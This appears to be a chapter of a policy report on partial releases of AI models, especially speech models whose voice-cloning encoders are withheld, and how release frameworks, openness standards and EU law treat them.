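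Microsoft first released VibeVoice in full, on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Eleven days later, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company removed the code because it had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say how many cases it had found or what they were.

In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, without the part that encodes recordings. Microsoft says it did this to prevent users from creating their own voice embeddings. It also added a watermark to the audio and a spoken notice that AI had generated it. Kyutai had treated watermarking and withholding the encoder as alternatives, but Microsoft did both. Withholding the encoder is meant to prevent fakes, and a watermark can help someone trace a fake after it has spread.

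### Did the restrictions hold?

Outsiders have restored some of the functions that developers withheld from such releases. Withholding a part therefore makes misuse harder, but how much harder depends on the skill and patience of the person trying to work around it.

Companies have also weakened their own restrictions. Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code in September 2025, but its list of models on Hugging Face still included the weights of the original 1.5B version in 2026. The list showed 35,100 downloads for that model and 649,000 for the restricted one, apparently for a single month. The restricted model is smaller and faster, so the difference is weak evidence of how users feel about the restriction. The download count shows that a speech model can become popular without voice copying.

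In January 2026, six months after withholding the encoder of its first speech model, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which runs on the user's own computer and can copy a voice from any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026) reports that five seconds of audio are enough. The model has 100 million weights and runs about six times faster than real time on two of a laptop's processor cores.

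Kyutai's terms for *Pocket TTS* forbid copying a voice without "explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai thus replaced a technical restriction with a legal one, which is harder to enforce. The model's documentation lists projects that use it, including one that lets players talk to video game characters who reply in their original voices, but does not say whether the actors agreed.

### The argument from substitutes

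In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team also published Qwen3-TTS, a speech model with voice copying included. It can copy a voice from three seconds of speech and covers ten languages. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training it on more than 5 million hours of recordings. The team released the models and the parts that encode recordings under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use.

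The software developer Simon Willison describes trying Qwen3-TTS on Hugging Face in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*. He recorded himself reading a page about his career, and the model then read a different text in his voice. The demo runs in a web browser, so he did not have to download the model, which takes up 4.54 gigabytes in its larger version and 2.52 in its smaller one. This matters for casual misuse because someone who would give up if a program needed a missing file can now open a web page instead.

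Substitutes existed before Qwen3-TTS. F5-TTS had been public since 2024, including its voice copying. *MegaTTS 3* (2025) reports that ByteDance's model copied voices more faithfully than most of its rivals, which included F5-TTS. So in March 2025, ByteDance withheld an improvement on voice copying that was already publicly available.

An impostor who mainly wanted the right voice already had a better public tool than Kyutai's model. In Kyutai's own English test, its model scored 77.1 for similarity to the original speaker. Of two models with public weights, CSM scored 82.5 and Chatterbox scored 70.3, though CSM made more mistakes with the words.

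*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, compared Qwen3-TTS with Chatterbox, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2 on audiobook-style reading, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS was the easiest to understand but was worse at rhythm and intonation. Automatic measures ranked the systems differently from human listeners, which is a reason to be cautious about companies' published similarity scores.

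A simple formula shows how substitutes affect the case for withholding. Suppose N people would misuse a model if they could. The missing encoder stops a share d of them, and a share s of those stopped switch to another model. The number prevented from misusing any model is

N × d × (1 − s)

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and withholding the encoder stops 900 of them from using it. If 20% of those 900 switch to another model, withholding the encoder prevents misuse by 720 people. If 95% switch, it prevents misuse by only 45. These figures are invented because nobody has measured what share of people are stopped or what share of those switch. Mistral withheld its encoder two months after Qwen3-TTS and Pocket TTS appeared, and those two models almost certainly increased the share who would switch. Mistral's choice therefore probably reduced misuse only slightly, if at all.

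OpenAI used similar reasoning for its filtered version of GLIDE when it tested what the model added to those already public. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a full release by pointing to the last one. Withholding part of a model helps most when the model is much better than the public alternatives, or when the developers of all the good models also withhold parts of theirs. A single full release of similar quality removes much of the benefit.

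### What legitimate users lose

A user called twpc asked ByteDance to publish the encoder in *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*. Twpc argued that withholding it prevents people from fully using, studying and improving the model, and that a community with access to every part could find weaknesses and make the system more secure.

The security argument is weaker. Developers can fix the faults that outside reviewers find in software, but a model that imitates a person without permission is working as designed, so there is no fault to fix. Reviewers could help build detectors of fake speech, but better detectors would not make the published model less capable.

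The complaint that withholding part of a model makes it harder to study is more serious. Baroudi and colleagues could run Qwen3-TTS on voices they chose and check its output with a fake-speech detector. With MegaTTS 3, they would have needed ByteDance's approval for each voice, and a study of whether the model copies some accents worse than others might need hundreds of voices.

People also have good personal reasons to copy a voice. Someone losing their speech to illness may want a computer to speak in their old voice, and may prefer not to send medical or family recordings to a company. Mistral's paid service and Kyutai's public donations both require users to share the recording.

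Developers can fairly reply that these users have other options, since a patient can run Pocket TTS or Qwen3-TTS at home. But impostors have the same options, which weakens the developers' case for withholding. These substitutes also do not help researchers who want to study MegaTTS 3 or Voxtral in particular. As substitutes improve, withholding prevents less misuse and harms ordinary users less, but it hinders researchers about as much as before.

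As a compromise, the developer could give vetted researchers the encoder if they agree not to pass it on. They could then test any voice without asking the developer to approve each one. The developer would have to check applicants and accept some risk of a leak.

### How to measure the effect on misuse

There appears to be no published measurement of voice misuse before and after a developer withheld or released an encoder. Microsoft's report of misuse comes closest, but it contains no numbers. The eleven days before Microsoft removed the code would also be a poor basis for comparison, because people who had downloaded the model could keep using it afterward.

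An experiment could measure how much of an obstacle the missing part is. Researchers would recruit several hundred people with ordinary computer skills and give each a recording of a volunteer who had agreed to be imitated. They would assign the participants at random to three groups:

- The first group may use only a model without its encoder.
- The second may use only the same model with its encoder.
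- The third gets the model without its encoder, but may also use anything else that is public.

After four hours, listeners who know the volunteers would judge whether the copies are convincing. Suppose 5% of the first group succeed, 80% of the second and 75% of the third. Withholding the encoder would reduce success by 75 percentage points if there were no substitutes, but by only 5 points given the substitutes that exist. Participants would have to work on secure computers so that they could not take the copies or the encoder home.

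This would measure what people can do, but not how often they do it. To measure frequency, researchers would need a steady sample of suspected fake calls and recordings from banks, phone companies and social networks, covering at least a year before and after a major release such as Qwen3-TTS. They would need to count all confirmed voice fakes as well as those from each model, since a fall in fakes from one model may only mean impostors have switched to another. They would also need to account for changes in how often victims report fraud.

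Tracing a recording to a particular model is the hardest part. If 10 in 10,000 recordings come from a certain model, a test that detects all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 110 recordings, about 100 of them wrongly. Watermarks like Microsoft's would make tracing more reliable, but only if the model adds them and impostors don't remove them. Researchers could estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on recordings made before the model existed.

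## How release frameworks, openness standards and law treat partial releases

Developers, standards bodies and regulators judge how open an AI release is using frameworks, standards and laws that work best for a single model that the developer either publishes or withholds. These lead to incomplete or conflicting conclusions about CLIP with DALL-E, AlphaEarth and Voxtral TTS, because each developer published one part of a system and withheld another.

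### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges releases on six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: outsiders cannot use any part of the system, though the developer may announce that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer publishes the system in steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
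3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's own website or app.
4. Cloud-based: outsiders' programs can send requests to the model, and the developer may also let them fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: outsiders can download the model but lack another component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: outsiders can download everything.

Solaiman also sorts what a developer can publish into three groups. The model itself includes the weights and the ability to query or adapt them. Components for risk analysis include the training data, an account of how the developer collected it, and test results. Components for replication include a technical paper, the training code and its settings. The groups overlap, since exact replication also requires the original training data, which Solaiman lists under risk analysis.

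On this scale, CLIP is downloadable, while DALL-E was close to fully closed when OpenAI announced it in January 2021. AlphaEarth's encoder was fully closed in July 2025 and has moved towards cloud-based access since Google began running it for selected customers. Voxtral TTS has a downloadable generator, but outsiders can use its encoder only through Mistral's service.

Assigning a single level to each release would hide these differences. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 6, CLIP scores 5 and DALL-E scores 1. Their average is 3, hosted access, but OpenAI didn't mainly offer either model that way. The lowest score would classify the release as fully closed and ignore everything outsiders built with CLIP, while the highest would classify it as downloadable, although nobody could download DALL-E's generator. Giving each part its own level avoids this problem. Solaiman acknowledges that the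 gradient does not capture every detail of a system's components.

AlphaEarth's vectors are harder to place, even with separate levels. They are a model's output, and none of the three groups includes outputs, yet Asterisk Labs used them to build an emulator. Solaiman designed the gradient for generative systems, so the omission is more a gap in coverage than a mistake.

A developer's chosen level of release may not last. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman warns that restricting downloads to approved people is also unreliable, because they can pass the files on.

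### Availability and access

Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguished whether a component is available from whether people can use it. It divided access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (including software and interfaces) and utility (qualities such as the languages and types of content a model handles).

Their example of resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose weights Meta published. At two bytes each, its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 graphics processor holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes 11 processors, and very long prompts require a twelfth. At about $25,000 each, the 12 processors alone cost about $300,000. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-4, but in early 2025 anyone could send it a million tokens of text for $10, which made it far more accessible to a student with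 a few questions.

The same distinction helps with partial releases. AlphaEarth's vectors do well on resourcing because people can use them on a laptop, but they have little utility for studying events shorter than a year. Voxtral's generator has high utility for narrating an audiobook when any pleasant voice will do, but almost no utility for copying a particular voice.

Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface also helps malicious people with few technical skills. Publishing weights that only specialists can run therefore makes misuse possible for fewer people, at least until someone builds a website that runs them.

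### Two openness standards

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, so the developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. An earlier draft required enough information about the data for a skilled person to recreate "a substantially equivalent system" with the same or similar data.

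The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to publish the training data itself. It argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, describe a stricter rule that requires a complete list of the data and, "when allowed", the dataset itself.

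*The Model Openness Framework*, a paper from March 2024, grades releases into three classes of openness. The lowest requires the model's architecture, final weights and documentation. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the highest adds the training data. Every required component needs an open licence. The Open Source Initiative based a draft checklist on this framework.

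The table applies both standards to the three releases. The verdicts are inferences from the criteria and not rulings by either organisation.

| Criterion | CLIP with DALL-E | AlphaEarth | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | CLIP yes, DALL-E's transformer no | No | Generator yes, encoder no |
| Code | For running CLIP, not for training it | No | For running the generator, not for training it |
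| Data information | Method described, sources not listed | Sources named and training locations published | Method described, recordings not published |
| Free use of what is published | Yes, MIT licence | Yes, for the vectors, CC BY 4.0 | No, non-commercial only |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Model Openness Framework | CLIP alone may reach the lowest class | No class | No class |

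All three fail the Open Source AI Definition, but for different reasons. The Open Source Initiative applies its requirements to individual components as well as whole systems, so CLIP could be judged without DALL-E. It would still fail because OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training code. OpenCLIP comes much closer, since LAION published the training code and a list of links to the training images.

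The lowest class of the Model Openness Framework requires a data card, a document describing the training data. OpenAI instead put a short section on data in CLIP's model card, so a strict assessor might decide that CLIP doesn't qualify.

Neither standard has a category for embeddings published without their encoder. AlphaEarth's vectors are an open dataset, since anyone can use, change and share them with attribution, but the model is not open. A ministry choosing a mapping product therefore needs to know whether the supplier is using "open" to describe the vectors or the model.

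### What laboratories disclose

A company that publishes weights is not necessarily open about other things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

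The fall of 18 points probably overstates the change in behaviour. The team rewrote many indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six companies. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

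Public weights are only one of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, yet they average 30. The index's middle group, which averages 36, consists of these three and four companies that withhold the weights of their flagship models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). This implies that the four average about 40. By contrast, the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), found that developers with public weights met 53% of the indicators on data, labour and computing, while closed developers met 9%.

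The index covers flagship models, so it does not rate CLIP, AlphaEarth or Voxtral TTS. In it, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, a weakness that matters for these three models too. An outsider with only a model's outputs is unlikely to discover such an overlap and may mistake a memorised answer for a good prediction.

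### Does European law cover an encoder?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The law describes these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a more practical test with two conditions:

- The developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the model.
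- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

An encoder such as CLIP fails the second condition because it produces only lists of numbers. It also fails the first. OpenAI trained its best version for two weeks on 256 V100 processors, each capable of at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even at full speed, that comes to

256 × 14 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10²²

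which is less than half the threshold.

An encoder that generates nothing is therefore probably outside the definition. This is an inference, as the Commission gives no example of an encoder. The Commission also includes a model that fails the test if it is unusually general and performs many distinct tasks well. A regulator could argue that CLIP qualifies because it can sort pictures into any categories a user can name. The counter-argument is that CLIP performs one task, comparing pictures with texts, on many subjects. The argument for inclusion would be stronger for a text encoder made from a large language model, because the training would far exceed the threshold and the encoder would retain much of what the language model learned.

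AlphaEarth's encoder is even less likely to qualify as a general-purpose model. The Commission gives a model of weather or physical systems as an example outside the definition, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations. If the encoder did qualify, withholding its weights would not exempt Google from the legal duties. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. By that reasoning, a company that sold only a general-purpose model's embeddings would still have duties for the model.

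Mistral may have used enough computing to meet the first condition, and Voxtral TTS meets the second because it generates speech. But the Commission's examples of models outside the definition include one trained only to turn text into speech, because its tasks are too narrow. The same reasoning probably applies to Voxtral TTS, with or without its encoder.

Developers who build on a published encoder may have to count the computation used to train it, because the Commission includes the training of incorporated weights in a new model's cumulative total. If that total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties such as risk assessment. A frozen CLIP encoder would add at most 0.4% of that threshold.

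These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission uses them for enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials sent their first formal questions to model providers on 24 August. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

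The definition appears unchanged since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same threshold and types of output, though it gives 2026 dates for guidelines that the Commission issued on 18 July 2025. It also covers the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that applies from July 2026 and mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems.

Another part of the AI Act may matter more for speech. From 2 December 2026, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark it in a form that software can detect. This duty applies whether or not the model is general-purpose, so it probably covers a company that offers Voxtral TTS as a service. Kyutai rejected marking as a way to deal with fake voices because it considered marking too easy to switch off.

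### The open-source exemption when a part is missing

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that release a general-purpose model as open source are exempt from some obligations, unless the model has systemic risk. They need not write technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

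To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and publish its weights, architecture and usage instructions. Voxtral TTS would fail on its licence alone, because the Commission excludes any licence limited to non-commercial use. Meta's Chameleon, released without image generation under a research-only licence, would fail for the same reason.

The guidelines do not discuss releases that have a permissive licence but a missing part, such as MegaTTS 3, so whether they qualify for the exemption has to be inferred. The answer depends on whether the encoder and the generator count as one model. If they do, the provider has withheld some of the model's weights and cannot claim the exemption. If they are two models, the generator could qualify alone, provided that outsiders can run and modify it without the encoder.

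The Commission requires providers to publish enough to enable "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". This wording favours judging a partial release by what the published part can do. On this reading, MegaTTS 3 has a reasonable claim to the exemption, because a speech generator with ready-made voices works without its encoder. OpenAI would not qualify by publishing only DALL-E's image autoencoder, which cannot turn a caption into a picture without the transformer.

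A developer that charges for the withheld part may lose the exemption. The Commission allows paid "premium versions" with extra features but denies the exemption if the model does not work without a paid service. Voice copying looks like an extra feature if the developer advertises the model as a text reader with 20 voices, but like the main function if it advertises the model as a voice copier. The question probably has no practical effect for speech models, because they fall outside the definition, but it would matter for a company that published a large model for text and images under a permissive licence and withheld its image encoder.

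### What outsiders can check without the model

The dispute over AlphaFold 3 was about whether a scientific paper about a model must come with a usable version of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the model's code. Scientists could submit a limited number of jobs to a website but could not run the model themselves. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest.

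The dispute over AlphaFold 3 ended in November 2024, when Google DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them for non-commercial use. University researchers could then repeat the tests. Companies still could not use the model, but outsiders had begun to publish their own versions, including Boltz-1, whose licence allows commercial use.

Even before November, scientists had one way to check AlphaFold 3 independently, which was to measure a protein's shape in a laboratory and compare it with the prediction. This tests a single result without access to the model, but it is slow and cannot confirm the average accuracy that the paper reports.

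Mathematics allows a much stronger check, for example when a company keeps a model private but publishes a theorem the model found, with a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone with the proof files can rerun the check, whether a person or a secret model wrote them. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than discovering that they are the factors of 8,051. Readers still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper. A valid proof doesn't show how much people helped the model, so readers would have to take the company's word for that.

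Embeddings carry no such proof, because a user cannot tell from a vector of 64 numbers which images or which version of the encoder produced it. A CLIP user can check by computing the embedding again. AlphaEarth users can test whether the vectors make good maps, but they cannot confirm that Google computed them as described. This matters in practice because the tested and published versions differ.

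Google could close much of the gap without publishing the encoder. It could let an independent auditor recompute 300 vectors chosen at random. If 1% of the published vectors were wrong, the auditor would find at least one error with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor could also run the published version on the paper's tests. Users would then have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have to rely solely on the company that made the product.

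### The marginal-risk test

Reproducibility is a reason to publish more, and the usual reason to publish less is misuse. The marginal-risk test asks how much harm a release would add to what people can already do with public tools. If P is everything already public, r is the new release and H is the expected harm, then

marginal risk = H(P together with r) − H(P)

OpenAI applied this test to its filtered GLIDE model. By the same test, CLIP's release in January 2021 had a large marginal effect, both for artists and for anyone who wanted offensive pictures, because the public had nothing comparable. Releasing the encoders of AlphaEarth and Voxtral TTS would probably add little now, because both have public substitutes.

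The marginal risk test is weaker for partial releases because its result depends on the order in which the parts are released. Suppose an encoder alone causes no harm, a generator alone causes 1 unit, and the two together cause 10. If the encoder comes out first, its marginal risk is 0 and the generator's is 10. If the generator comes out first, its marginal risk is 1 and the encoder's is 9. The total harm is 10 units either way, but at least 9 of those units are attributed to the developer who publishes last.

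A developer can reduce this problem by testing a part with components that outsiders do not have yet but probably will soon. Before publishing an encoder, for example, it could test the encoder with its own unreleased generator. OpenAI was in a position to do this with CLIP and DALL-E. The test would have suggested what outsiders might achieve once someone published a generator of similar quality.

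### Judging parts separately or together

One argument for judging each part of a model separately is that outsiders use the parts separately. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used CLIP's text encoder without needing DALL-E. A rule that rated only complete systems would have given OpenAI no credit for publishing CLIP, and might have discouraged it from publishing anything. Separate judgments are also practical, because an encoder's developer can document its training and tests but cannot list every generator that someone may attach to it.

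The main objection is that a developer could split a system to avoid a duty. European regulators have anticipated this for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat several connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. That rule covers systems in use, not published models, but the same reasoning could apply to an encoder and a generator that a company designed to work together.

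Copyright law is another reason to look beyond single parts. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) divide the making of AI content into eight stages, from the original creative works to the adjustment of a finished system. They argue that choices at one stage change the legal risks at others. For example, whether a generated picture is fair use under American law can depend on how someone assembled the training data. LAION used CLIP to choose its pictures, so a court that examined only a finished generator trained on them would miss part of why the generator learned what it did.

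The best way to treat a partial release depends on the purpose. A description of what outsiders can download should list the parts separately, since a single label for the whole system will mislead some readers. An assessment of misuse should cover the combinations that people are likely to build. Checking a performance claim requires the parts that produced the result, which for Voxtral's voice copying are the encoder and the generator.
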